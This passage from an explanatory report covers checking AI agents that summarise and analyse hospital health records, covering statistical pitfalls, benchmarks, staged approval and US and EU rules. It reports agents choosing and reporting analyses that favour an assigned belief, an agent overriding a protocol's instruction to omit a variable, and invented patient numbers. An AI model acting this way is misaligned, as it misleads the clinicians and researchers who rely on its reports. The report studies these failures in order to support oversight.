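An agent can also link every statement to its source, so a reader can open the note or test result behind it. This makes checking faster, but a real record may still not support the statement linked to it.

*Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (2025), which used simulated family doctors' records, describes an AI summary that attributed an increase in a patient's diabetes medication to "worsening control". A link to the prescription would have looked convincing, because the dose had gone up. But according to the full record, the dose was increased because the patient had tolerated the starting dose. Nobody had yet repeated the HbA1c test.

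A reviewer has to check each part of a claim separately, including the reason, the date and words such as "severe" or "stable". If several links lead to notes with the same wording, the reviewer should find the oldest one, because the rest may be copies. A claim that something is absent, such as "no history of diabetes", has no row to link to, so the agent should instead list the tables, codes and dates it searched.

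A reader can't find omissions by checking a summary's source links. If the agent leaves out patient 417's HbA1c of 6.8%, every sentence in the summary can still be correctly sourced.

### Whether clinicians notice the errors

Hospitals usually rely on a clinician to catch the agent's errors. Stanford's estimates for ChatEHR add up to more than two unsupported or contradictory statements per summary. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* (2026), a study of health professionals who use generative AI for documentation, points out that the text is fluent whether or not it is correct.

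AI summaries can be as good as clinicians' own. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments* (2026), reviewers who did not know who had written each one-line summary rated the AI's higher than the physicians' for accuracy, completeness and usefulness. In the 2025 comparison of family doctors' records, the AI summary received the higher average rating in only 25 of 70 cases. Reviewers noticed 11 inaccuracies in the AI summaries and 12 in the clinicians'. An agent's summary therefore doesn't need to be perfect to be as good as current practice, although the reviewers may have missed some errors.

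*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026) collected 147 comments from 10 physicians who used AI summaries built into their record system. Most of the feedback was positive. The inaccuracies they reported were more often missing or confusing information than invented facts. One summary described a patient's narrowed heart valve as "severe" when it was recorded as "moderate" in the notes, a difference that could affect whether a doctor recommends surgery. The physician caught that mistake, but these comments can't be used to count the mistakes that physicians missed.

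Human review removes some errors. *For the record* (2026), a review of software that drafts notes from speech, cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked the drafts. But a clinician checking notes from a consultation usually remembers what the patient said. A doctor reading an agent's summary of ten years of records has no such memory, and would have to read the chart to find an omission.

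Experts can also follow advice they would have rejected on their own. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
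|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists could see the images they were judging, yet most of them still accepted the wrong suggestions. Text summaries might make this worse, because confident prose can sound more reliable than it is, but *Augmentation or erosion* found no study that had tested this directly. The effect could also be weaker when a doctor can check a summary's claims against a test result, because rating a mammogram takes more judgement than reading "moderate" in a report.

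A hospital can test how well its clinicians catch errors before it relies on them to do so. Testers plant errors, including some omissions, in summaries of old charts and ask doctors to use the summaries in the time they would normally have. Other doctors work from the same charts without a summary. The testers count how many planted errors the first group found. They also compare the two groups' conclusions, because a missed error, such as a wrong date, may have no effect on the diagnosis. Most of the summaries should contain no planted error, because doctors who find mistakes often will check more carefully than usual.

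## Checking findings about groups of patients

A doctor can check an agent's statement about one patient by opening the patient's chart, but no single chart can confirm a finding about 40,000 patients, such as "insulin in hospital raises the risk of death". Even if the agent read every record correctly, this finding could be wrong, because the patients who received insulin were probably sicker to begin with.

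Findings about groups of patients in health records come from observational studies, which compare patients whom doctors treated differently in ordinary care. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments at random. *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024) reports that in some specialties, good evidence supports fewer than 20% of daily medical decisions, and proposes that an agent could run a new study on patient records when a clinician asks a question. Frisch, Fronstin and Zema (2026), in *Evaluating the Feasibility of Using Agentic AI for Clinical Outcomes Research*, suggest that agents could make large databases usable for health staff who have no programmers to help them.

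### How an agent runs a study

Suppose a user asks whether a rehabilitation course after a heart attack prevents deaths. The agent has to:

1. define the cohort, such as adults leaving hospital after a first heart attack
2. define the exposure, here attending the course
3. define the outcome, such as death from any cause
4. choose when follow-up starts and ends
5. adjust for other differences between people who attended and people who didn't, such as age
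6. estimate the effect, often as a risk ratio (the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other)
7. write a report

Researchers often make these choices through target trial emulation, in which they describe the randomised trial they would have liked to run and then imitate it with records. According to *Information Set Emulation* (2026), this method specifies the treatments, eligibility, starting point, follow-up, outcomes and analysis. Human researchers often get these choices wrong too. In *Large Language Models as Co-Pilots for Causal Inference in Medical Studies*, Alaa, Phillips and colleagues (2024) name confounding and badly aligned treatment and measurement times among the flaws in many published studies.

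### Confounding

Confounding occurs when something that affects the outcome also affects who gets the treatment. In an invented example, insulin has no effect on deaths, but doctors give it more often to severely ill patients, whose blood sugar tends to rise.

| | Received insulin | No insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 160 of 800 died (20%) | 40 of 200 died (20%) |
| Less ill | 4 of 200 died (2%) | 16 of 800 died (2%) |
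| All patients | 164 of 1,000 died (16.4%) | 56 of 1,000 died (5.6%) |

Overall, patients on insulin died nearly three times as often as other patients. The difference disappears when the agent adjusts for how ill patients were, by comparing those who were equally ill. But an agent can adjust only for what the database records, which may not include a doctor's impression that a patient looked very unwell.

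Adjusting for the wrong variable also causes errors. If a treatment saves lives by preventing kidney failure, an agent that compares only patients with the same kidney outcome will miss some of the benefit. This is an easy mistake to make in MIMIC-IV, whose undated diagnosis codes don't show whether the kidney failure came before the treatment. A variable that the agent derives from notes can have the same problem if some of the notes were written after treatment began. *Information Set Emulation* therefore checks whether an AI-derived variable is admissible for its role in the analysis before checking whether it improves the estimate.

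### Follow-up that starts too early

Suppose 1,000 patients leave hospital after a heart attack and the rehabilitation course starts 90 days later. By then, 100 have died. Half of the 900 survivors attend the course. It has no effect, so 10% of those who attend and 10% of those who don't die during the rest of the year.

To test whether a course held after discharge reduces deaths, an agent might label each patient as "attended" or "did not attend" and count deaths from the day they left hospital. If it found 45 deaths among 450 attenders (10%) and 145 among 550 others (26%), a course with no effect would appear to cut deaths by more than 60%, because everyone who died before the course counts as not attending. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias, since attenders must have survived until the course.

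The remedy is to start follow-up on day 90 and include only patients who are still alive, which gives 10% in both groups.

### Wrong labels

Errors about individual patients carry over into the group result and don't simply cancel out. Suppose 10,000 patients take a drug and 10,000 don't, and 2% of those who take it have internal bleeding, compared with 1% of those who don't, so the true risk ratio is 2.0. An agent identifies bleeding from the notes with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity in both groups.

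| | Took the drug | Did not take it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who bled | 200 | 100 |
| Of these, found by the agent | 190 | 95 |
| False alarms | 196 | 198 |
| Total the agent reports | 386 | 293 |

The agent's risk ratio is 386 ÷ 293, or about 1.3. The false alarms are almost equal in the two groups and outnumber the real cases, so they dilute the difference. Missed cases distort the ratio less. With no false alarms and a sensitivity of only 70%, the agent would find 140 and 70 cases, and the ratio would still be 2.0. When the outcome is rare, a hospital should therefore prioritise specificity. Increasing it to 99.9% in this example would raise the ratio to 1.9.

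Labels can also show an effect that doesn't exist if their accuracy differs between the groups. Doctors may mention bleeding more often when a patient takes a blood thinner, even if only to rule it out, and the agent may mistake some of these mentions for actual bleeds. Suppose the true risk is 1% and the agent's sensitivity is 95% in both groups, but its specificity is 98% for patients on the drug and 99% for the rest. The agent then reports 293 cases per 10,000 patients on the drug and 194 per 10,000 among the rest, a risk ratio of 1.5. Chart reviewers need to measure the agent's accuracy separately in each group.

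### Many analyses, one report

A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. If an agent tests for 200 effects that do not exist, about 10 of the results will pass that threshold by chance (200 × 0.05). If the report mentions only those 10, they will look like real effects.

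One standard correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05 ÷ 200 = 0.00025. This keeps the chance of at least one false positive to 5% or less, but it also means missing some real effects. It works only if someone knows that there were 200 tests. It also does not correct for confounding, which can produce a very small p-value in a large database.

An agent can also try many analyses of one question, for instance by changing the age limits or the list of adjustments. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about four research questions, including whether coffee affects health. The agents had the same data and were told to analyse it rigorously. Each tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and chose one to report. Agents given the belief that coffee is good for people reported more favourable effects than those given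 the opposite belief.

Agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round. They diverged when choosing what to try next, and again when choosing which analysis to report. On a question about immigration and support for welfare, one agent accepted a negative result as evidence, while an agent with the opposite belief attributed much the same result to confounding and adjusted further. The two sides reported opposing effects even after the researchers scrambled those data to remove any real relationship.

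A reader of the final report would rarely notice this. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the analyses, and a majority of human experts passed 78% of a sample of 40 analyses. Each run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a researcher who dislikes an answer can cheaply run the analysis again.

Other tests suggest that explicit pressure affects agents' conclusions more than belief in the hypothesis does. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) analysed 4,946 runs on three non-clinical datasets. Telling agents that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible made a modest difference, but agents encouraged to search for support endorsed the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than sceptical agents did. Miao and colleagues may have seen a larger effect of belief because their agents had 100 results to choose from.

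### Reproducing published studies

*Large language model-based agents for automated research reproducibility* (Dobbins, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes an early test of agents on medical research. A team of GPT-4o agents tried to reproduce 35 findings from five published studies, using data from US Alzheimer's centres. On average, the agents approximately reproduced 53.2% of a study's findings, even though their instructions included the abstracts that reported those findings. When reproducing one study, they left out the adjustment for age, sex and education. The omission was not entirely the agents' fault, because the original paper referred readers elsewhere for some details of its methods.

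*Can LLM Agents Generate Real-World Evidence?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger test, RWE-bench, built from 162 published studies of MIMIC-IV. The agent receives a study's methods without its results, builds the cohort, writes the analysis code in R and answers questions about the findings. To succeed, it must answer every multiple-choice question correctly, estimate effects in the same direction as the published ones, and match the paper on which results are statistically significant.

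The researchers ran six models in up to three agent programs, which manage a model's tools and memory.

| Model | RWEAgent | OpenHands | MLAB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.9% | 35.0% | 31.1% |
| o4-mini | 35.2% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4.1 | 30.9% | 1.2% | 10.3% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 30.4% | 29.4% | not tested |
| GLM-4.7 | 29.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.2% | not tested | not tested |

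GPT-4.1 did badly in OpenHands largely because it often stopped after the first answer to ask whether to continue. A hospital therefore has to test the model and the program together. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

Even a high score would not show whether the agents could choose a good study design, because they received a finished one. The test also compares their results with the published result, so an agent that faithfully reproduces a confounded study gets full marks.

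Li, He and colleagues also had GPT-5 check up to 100 patients from each RWEAgent cohort against the study's criteria. Qwen3-30B-A3B, the smallest model, produced 88 invalid cohorts, 27 of which contained invented patient numbers. Some disagreements came from vague protocols. For example, one study excluded patients with "malignant cancer", and models differed on whether that covered someone with only a history of breast cancer. This check finds patients who don't belong in a cohort, but not eligible patients the agent left out.

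Better guidance about the database can make an agent much more accurate at selecting patients. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a Mayo Clinic system that gives the agent written local rules, such as how to tell a drug order from a dose given, at the step where it needs them. In complex synthetic databases, the system produced fully correct cohorts in 95.1% of attempts, compared with 60.4% when the agent had to search the same rules itself. Both figures were obtained after one study requirement was clarified. HealthFlow, another agent system that the team adapted for comparison, ran without error in 41 of 48 attempts on the largest database but produced a fully correct cohort in only one. In 23 attempts it returned an empty cohort, although eligible patients existed.

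The evidence from real hospital requests is weaker. In 13 past Mayo Clinic studies, the system selected 61% of the tables that human analysts had used, up from 27% without the local rules.

### Evidence for each claim

An agent's conclusion may not follow from its numbers, even when the numbers are right. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), telling one agent to look for confirmation raised the number of runs in which it reached a supportive conclusion from 2 to 18 out of 20, while its estimates barely changed.

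ProCARE, from October 2026, is designed to prevent unsupported conclusions. The system first records what each database field means and what it can support. It then turns the user's question into a structured plan and checks the code against it. A claim can enter the report only with an "evidence certificate", which links it to a result file, the code that produced the result, the relevant part of the plan, the data fields used and any assumptions. The software removes claims without a certificate or rewrites them as limitations. For example, it can allow "patients on the drug died less often" but block "the drug prevented deaths".

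Fan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ProCARE*, tested the system on 36 tasks using records of 1,295 people with liver cancer.

| System | Unsupported claims in the report |
|---|---|
| ProCARE | 6% |
| ProCARE without certificates | 26% |
| Codex | 14% |
| Claude Code | 16% |

The code ran 92% of the time with or without certificates, so the certificates helped only with the writing. The comparison with Codex and Claude Code, two general coding agents, is less reliable because the scoring relied partly on ProCARE's own description of the data. On three public health datasets, ProCARE's code ran in only 58% to 64% of tasks.

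A certificate shows where a claim came from. Fan and colleagues say that passing the checks does not show that a study has adequately addressed confounding. For example, the faulty rehabilitation study could have a complete certificate for its figures of 10% and 26%.

### Checks before using a finding

The first safeguard is to fix a protocol before seeing any results. It should state the seven choices listed earlier, the main analysis and any alternatives. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), which re-examines 324 finance papers, shows how to enforce this with agents. The agents that rebuild the data are not allowed to test the treatment's effect on any outcome, and an agent fixes the list of alternative analyses before any agent runs one. A hospital could similarly withhold the outcome table until a researcher has approved the cohort.

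The report should also give the number of analyses run, including failed and abandoned ones. This count should come from the system's log, because the agent's account may omit attempts and a colleague may have asked another agent the same question. Readers need to know if the main result is a risk ratio of 0.7 but most reasonable alternative analyses give ratios near 1.0.

Researchers can look for confounding by testing a negative control, which is an outcome that the treatment cannot affect. If flu vaccination appears to halve deaths in winter but also halves them in summer, when there is little flu, the vaccinated people were probably healthier from the start. Testing many controls is more informative. Among 50 outcomes with no real effect, two or three should have p-values below 0.05 by chance, so 15 would suggest that the analysis is biased. Finding no more than expected is weaker evidence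 that the analysis is sound, because confounding might affect only the outcome of interest.

Researchers can also test the method on a question that a randomised trial has already answered. *TrialCalibre* (Habibdoust and Song, 2025) proposes agents that would do this and use any disagreement with the trial's result to correct a later study, but it describes a concept rather than a working system.

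Repeating an analysis in a second database can reveal whether a result depends on one hospital's coding or patients. Bertran and colleagues cite earlier research in which estimates for the same drug and outcome changed direction depending on the database and study design. If both hospitals use the OMOP data format, one can send its analysis code to the other and receive only totals, so neither has to share patient records. Agreement between the two makes a result more credible but doesn't prove it, because doctors at both hospitals may give the drug to the same kind of patient, which could bias both estimates in the same way.

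Someone who understands both the statistics and the database has to read the code. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) describes 27 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on data from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. In seven of the nine runs where the agent wrote its own plan, its code mishandled values exactly at a cut-off and omitted the same 184 eyes from a cohort of 5,978, so repeating the run would not have exposed the mistake.

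The researchers' detailed plan mostly fixed the cohort, but the agent then added the number of injections to its statistical model, although the researchers had told it in the plan to leave this out and explained why. In four runs, this weakened the estimated link between better starting vision and later good vision, as the hazard ratio (a comparison of how quickly an event happens) fell from 1.43 to between 1.22 and 1.26. The agent did not test the model's assumptions in any of the original runs. When the researchers asked for these tests, it did them in 17 of 18 runs, so the protocol should require them.

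In another run, the agent reversed a result and reported that patients with better starting vision kept good vision for less time. It called this paradoxical and explained it confidently. A clinician might have questioned the claim, but only the code showed that the agent had split the patients' follow-up into too many intervals.

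## Approving the system and watching it in use

An agent that passes every test described so far has still worked only on old records. Real use adds unfinished charts, hurried doctors and software updates. A hospital can limit the damage from unexpected mistakes by approving the agent in stages, letting it influence more patients' care only after it has passed the previous stage.

### Four stages of approval

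Approval starts with testing the agent on the hospital's own past records, using the retrieval questions and chart reviews from the earlier sections. The agent has to reach an accuracy that the hospital set in advance for one specific use, because success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. In an early Stanford pilot, Shah and colleagues found two-thirds of the summaries written for an ear, nose and throat clinic usable. When they had a model draft shift summaries for nurses, only one in eight was usable.

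The next step is a silent run, in which the agent works on live records but the clinicians treating the patients can't see its answers. Reviewers later compare the answers with the charts, which exposes timing errors that a test on finished records would miss. For example, an agent that relied on billing codes would do well on past records but badly on the ward, where a patient's diabetes code might not exist until she has gone home. A silent run also shows how many patients the agent would flag each day. The hospital needs a rule for urgent findings before the run starts, because a reviewer who sees that a patient has an untreated infection can't withhold that for the sake of the test.

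In supervised use, a small group of clinicians uses the agent's answers but checks each one against the chart before acting on it. This stage must show that they catch the agent's errors in the time they actually have. Stanford began with 15 users in January 2025 and had about 150 by June. In a sample from July, summaries contained an average of 2.49 statements that the record contradicted or did not support. The team presented its findings to hospital leaders in August and opened the tool to about 7,000 clinicians in September. The average over the next three months was 2.33, so the pilot had given a fairly good estimate of the error rate in wider use.

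Before wider use begins, the hospital should write down the conditions for stopping the agent. Some events justify switching it off at once, such as an answer based on the wrong patient's chart or a serious injury linked to an answer. Other conditions depend on the error rate. Suppose the hospital approved an agent that makes a significant error in 2% of answers, and reviewers check 100 random answers a week, expecting to find two errors. If the hospital pauses the agent whenever they find six or more, chance alone would cause a pause in about 1.5% of weeks, or less than once a year on average. If the true error rate rose to 8%, the chance of a pause in any one week would be 82%.

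### Matching the evidence to the use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has suggested judging the risk of generative AI by what the software does and the consequences of an error, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A hospital can use the same two criteria to decide how much evidence to demand.

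| Use | Likely harm from an error | Evidence before wider use |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a document | A doctor loses time or misses an older report | A local retrieval test, including requests for documents that don't exist, and a short supervised period |
| Selecting patients for review | Nobody reviews a patient who needed it | Chart review of unflagged patients as well as flagged ones, and a silent run to count false alarms |
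| Informing treatment | A patient gets the wrong treatment or none | All of the above, thousands of reviewed cases, supervised use with a comparison group and, if possible, a trial |

A doctor who asks for last year's heart scan sees at once if the agent has opened the wrong document. When a screening agent fails to flag a patient, nobody has a similar chance to catch the error, so using an agent for screening requires more evidence, even though the agent recommends no treatment.

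### How many cases without a serious error

Finding no serious errors in a test doesn't mean that the agent never makes any. If the true error rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance that *n* cases contain no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%. For small *p*, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*), so

e^(−*pn*) = 0.05, which gives *pn* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*

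After 300 cases without a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a serious error, and more if any occur.

| Serious errors found | 95% upper limit | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | about 6,300 |

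At ten minutes per case, 3,000 reviews take 500 hours. The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 6/*n* and the hospital needs 6,000 cases. The cases must also resemble real use. Three thousand questions about 50 patients provide much less information than one question about each of 3,000 patients, because one misleading chart can cause the same error many times.

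Even a serious error rate of 1 in 1,000 questions may be too high. Shah and colleagues estimate that about 100 people use ChatEHR each day and ask about three questions each. At 300 questions a day, that rate would mean a serious error roughly every three days.

### When the model, prompt or database changes

Those 3,000 cases are evidence about one combination of model, prompt, tools and database. A new model may misinterpret questions that the old one answered correctly. Even a few extra words in a prompt can change the results, as the de-identification tests showed.

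A change in the database can do as much damage, even if the agent stays the same. Suppose a laboratory switches from reporting HbA1c as a percentage to mmol/mol. Patient 417's 6.8% becomes 51, and a healthy person's 5.4% becomes about 36. An agent that still looks for values of 6.5 or more would classify everyone as diabetic.

Shah and colleagues rerun the test cases for each automation whenever a model is updated or withdrawn. They also periodically re-extract some of the test patients' records, which can reveal a broken data feed or a change in how staff document care. Griot et al., whose hospital in Brussels runs its own assistant, first test a new model on medical exam questions and internal tasks. Physicians from several specialties then try the model in real work for a fixed period, and the hospital releases or rejects it based on their feedback. The exam questions are the weakest part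 of this process because they don't test whether a model can find information in a patient's chart.

A new model can match the old one's overall score but make different errors. For example, if each answers 190 of 200 questions correctly, the new model may fail ten questions that the old one got right. Reviewers should compare the two models case by case, and can save time by reading only the answers that differ. When an outside company hosts the model, the contract should require notice of any change and let the hospital stay on the approved version until it has finished testing the new one.

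### What hospitals have seen in live use

The Brussels hospital, Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, began with a one-month pilot in which 28 physicians from nine specialties used the assistant inside their record system. Eighteen used it daily and five gave up after trying it. The hospital then opened it to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between 8 May and 13 October 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations with it, and 532 of them used it at least once a week.

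The pilot physicians rated 47 of 815 replies (5.8%), 25 of them positively. After the wider release, users rated fewer than 1% of replies, with 90 positive ratings and 100 negative ones. If one conversation in 100 had contained a serious error (about 149 in all) and users had rated 1% of these, the hospital would have learned of one or two. Users are probably more likely to rate a bad answer than a good one, but only if they notice that it is bad.

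Individual ratings can mislead as well. One pilot physician gave an answer a thumbs up but commented that it had misreported an operation on a patient's eye muscles. Another marked a statement about palliative care as invented because it wasn't in the notes, but added that it was true. Griot et al. conclude that ratings alone are a poor way to supervise the system, and suggest sampling conversations at random or having a second model check for unsafe answers. Only the random sample gives an unbiased error rate. The second model could check far more conversations, but it may miss the same errors as the first.

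The Brussels figures also show why a hospital should check what people use an agent for. Over five months, most conversations involved finding information, summarising or writing notes, but in 1,643 of them (11%) users asked for help with clinical decisions. If a hospital had approved the assistant only for finding documents, those conversations would have fallen outside its approval.

At Stanford, about 5% of users give feedback on the chat tool, and two-thirds of it is positive. The automations provide better information because staff respond to each flag as part of their work. Clinicians agreed with 81% of the flags for patients who might be suitable for hospice care, but only 20% of the patients they agreed about were referred to inpatient hospice. Measuring agreement alone would have greatly overstated the effect on care.

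The publisher Elsevier is testing a version of ClinicalKey AI, its medical reference tool, that can also search a patient's chart. By November 2026, about 56 clinicians at four sites had submitted more than 1,500 evaluations, and they rated the tool highly for usefulness in almost 98% of them, according to Health Data Management's *Elsevier reports high usefulness ratings for AI that searches charts* (2026). These ratings are an encouraging sign that clinicians want the tool, but they don't show how often it missed relevant information, whether clinicians acted on its answers or whether patients did better. An answer based on an old medication list can seem useful to a doctor who doesn't know the list is old. The clinicians also averaged about 27 evaluations each, so these are not 1,500 independent opinions. Elsevier's figure of more than 1,200 hospital sites refers to the broader product,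 not the version that reads charts.

### Why trials are hard to run

Neither the Brussels study nor the ClinicalKey figures include patient outcomes. Griot et al. deliberately left them out because measuring them would have required a controlled study. They cite a prospective study by Vrdoljak and colleagues in which OpenAI's o1 model correctly diagnosed 97.3% of 73 real emergency cases, with overall quality ratings similar to physicians'. The study had far too few cases to rule out rare, serious errors. Even if o1 had diagnosed every case correctly, the upper limit on its error rate would have been about 4%. MIRA's test was larger, but it used a simulated hospital.

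A trial would randomly choose which patients' doctors receive the agent's findings, then compare outcomes in the two groups of patients. The main obstacle is the number of patients needed, which is about 13,500 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in readmissions from 10% to 9%. Doctors who see the agent's findings for one patient may also treat their other patients differently. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole wards, but this requires more patients.

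A hospital can run a smaller trial if it measures something closer to the agent's task. Suppose half of patients with a single HbA1c result in the diabetic range have a repeat test within three months. A trial with about 400 patients in each group could detect an increase to 60%. Such an increase would show that the agent's findings changed patients' care, which usefulness ratings can't show, though it wouldn't prove that those patients live longer.

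### The US rules

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains when software that advises health professionals is not a medical device. The software must meet four legal criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from tests and monitors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a laboratory result or a discharge summary.
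3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, instead of relying mainly on the software.

An agent that looks for undiagnosed diabetes could meet all four criteria. The guidance's examples of software that can fall outside device regulation include a program that analyses blood glucose results and a pre-diabetes diagnosis from the patient's record, then lists possible next steps. FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements when software gives only one recommendation because only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria.

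Small changes can turn the same agent into a device. A single glucose result counts as medical information, but readings from a continuous glucose monitor form a pattern, and software that analyses a pattern is a device. FDA acknowledges a continuum between the two, and the 20 readings from patient 417's ward stay fall somewhere on it. Software that warns staff of a life-threatening condition such as sepsis is also a device, partly because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check its reasoning. Software that gives its recommendations to patients is a device too.

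The fourth criterion is the hardest for an agent to meet. FDA recommends identifying the information the software needs, describing in plain language how its makers developed and validated it, and pointing out missing data. An ordinary program uses the same inputs each time, so its maker can list them once, but an agent may choose different tables for every question and would have to list them in every answer. FDA also wants users to have the results of validation studies, but no study can cover every question a user might type. The rules classify software by its intended purpose, but users can ask the same chat box to find an old letter or answer a question about sepsis.

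In August 2026 FDA asked for comments on how to regulate generative AI in medical devices, in a discussion paper called *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which is not draft guidance. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, the paper raises the possibility of testing the whole device as a hospital would use it, including how it acts as an agent. Clinical checks could range from tests on past records and silent runs to prospective studies, though not every device would need a prospective study. FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in exchange for continuous monitoring afterwards. The Brussels experience suggests that this would be risky if the monitoring relied on voluntary feedback.

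The FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI over the coming year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). MedTech Dive reports that no medical device on the market yet uses generative AI in a regulated way. Tools that hospitals build for themselves are another regulatory gap. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should create separate rules for AI that academic medical centres develop and use, which would neither treat it as a commercial device nor leave it unregulated (RAPS, *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*).

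### The EU rules

Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is generally a medical device in the EU, even if a doctor can check its reasoning. Most such software falls into class IIa or higher, so an outside body must normally assess it. A hospital that builds a device for its own use can avoid this assessment if it meets conditions on safety, quality management and documentation, and can explain why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The Brussels hospital used this exemption and declared its assistant an in-house class IIa device.

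The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI medical devices that need an outside assessment. Developers must manage risks, document the system, have it record events automatically, and design it for human oversight. Hospitals must assign trained staff to that oversight, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. An agent that queries records would therefore need usable logs and someone with the authority to stop it.

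These duties don't apply yet. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Another firm, CMS, gives the new starting dates as 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices and 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems. The standalone systems include software that decides which emergency patients to treat first. In-house devices don't fit neatly into the Act, because they don't go through the outside assessment that makes a medical device high-risk. Griot et al. followed many of the high-risk requirements anyway, including version control and user training. The Act exempts AI developed and used solely for scientific research, which may cover an agent built only to count patients for studies.

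Researchers will face separate rules under the European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation on access to health records across the EU. Most of its provisions on secondary use, which covers purposes such as research and policy rather than the patient's own care, apply from 26 March 2029. A researcher will apply to a national body for a permit that states the purpose. The body will provide anonymised data, or pseudonymised data if the purpose requires it, in a secure environment from which users can take only anonymous results. The regulation bans attempts to re-identify patients and prohibits using the data for purposes such as setting insurance premiums.

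Under those rules, an agent would have to run inside the secure environment and could not send records to an outside model service. But the regulation has no specific provisions for agents. A permit authorises people to use data for a stated purpose, and an agent with access to the whole dataset could go beyond that purpose in a single query. The access limits and logs described earlier would have to prevent or detect this.

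### Reporting standards

Reporting standards list what researchers should disclose so that readers can judge a study. They don't set a minimum accuracy, so a study can meet every requirement even if the agent it describes performs poorly.

TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, is a reporting guideline for studies of language models in health care. Its 19 main items include the model's version, the prompts, the data and how people judged the output, so it suits a test on past records. DECIDE-AI, from 2022, covers the first small studies of AI decision support with real patients, so it suits supervised use. Researchers who follow it report how clinicians used the system, how often they disagreed with it, what errors occurred and whether the software changed during the study.

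DECIDE-AI came out before ChatGPT, and neither standard was designed for agents that choose their own queries. A hospital's report should also include the tools and permissions the agent had, the version of the database, the number of runs per question and how often the agent declined to answer. Without these details, another hospital can't tell whether it is considering the same system.

### Who answers for an error

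Hospitals usually leave responsibility with the clinician. Griot et al. describe their assistant as optional and say it leaves clinical responsibilities unchanged. Holding the doctor responsible is reasonable when they can check a sentence against a scan report, but less fair when the agent leaves something out of a long summary, because the doctor would have to read the whole chart to notice.

Suppose an agent tells a surgeon that patient 417 has no sign of diabetes, and the patient develops a serious infection because nobody controls her blood sugar. The log may show that the hospital had not given the agent access to outpatient tests, which would be the hospital's mistake. It may show that the supplier changed the model without notice, or that the agent also reported the patient's HbA1c of 6.8% and the surgeon ignored it. More than one of these can be true, and without a log nobody could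 tell which.

Courts in the US generally ask whether a clinician acted as a reasonable professional would have, and patients can also sue a hospital for its own negligence. Whether the FDA considers the software a device doesn't settle either kind of claim. In the EU, a revised directive on defective products covers software that goes on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive also treats an organisation that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, so a hospital that builds its own agent may be liable as one.

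Before approving an agent, a hospital should name a clinician responsible for each use of it, a person responsible for the data, and someone who can switch the agent off at night. The contract should require the supplier to keep the records needed to investigate an error.

### What patients are told

Patients may want to know that an agent reads their records, and will want to know if it finds something. A general notice can tell them that the agent reads records, but findings about a particular patient need more care. Under the GDPR, a hospital must tell patients why it processes their data and who receives it, including any outside company that runs the model. Shah and colleagues recommend telling patients when AI influences decisions about their care, and note that patients may expect a person to have checked the AI's work.

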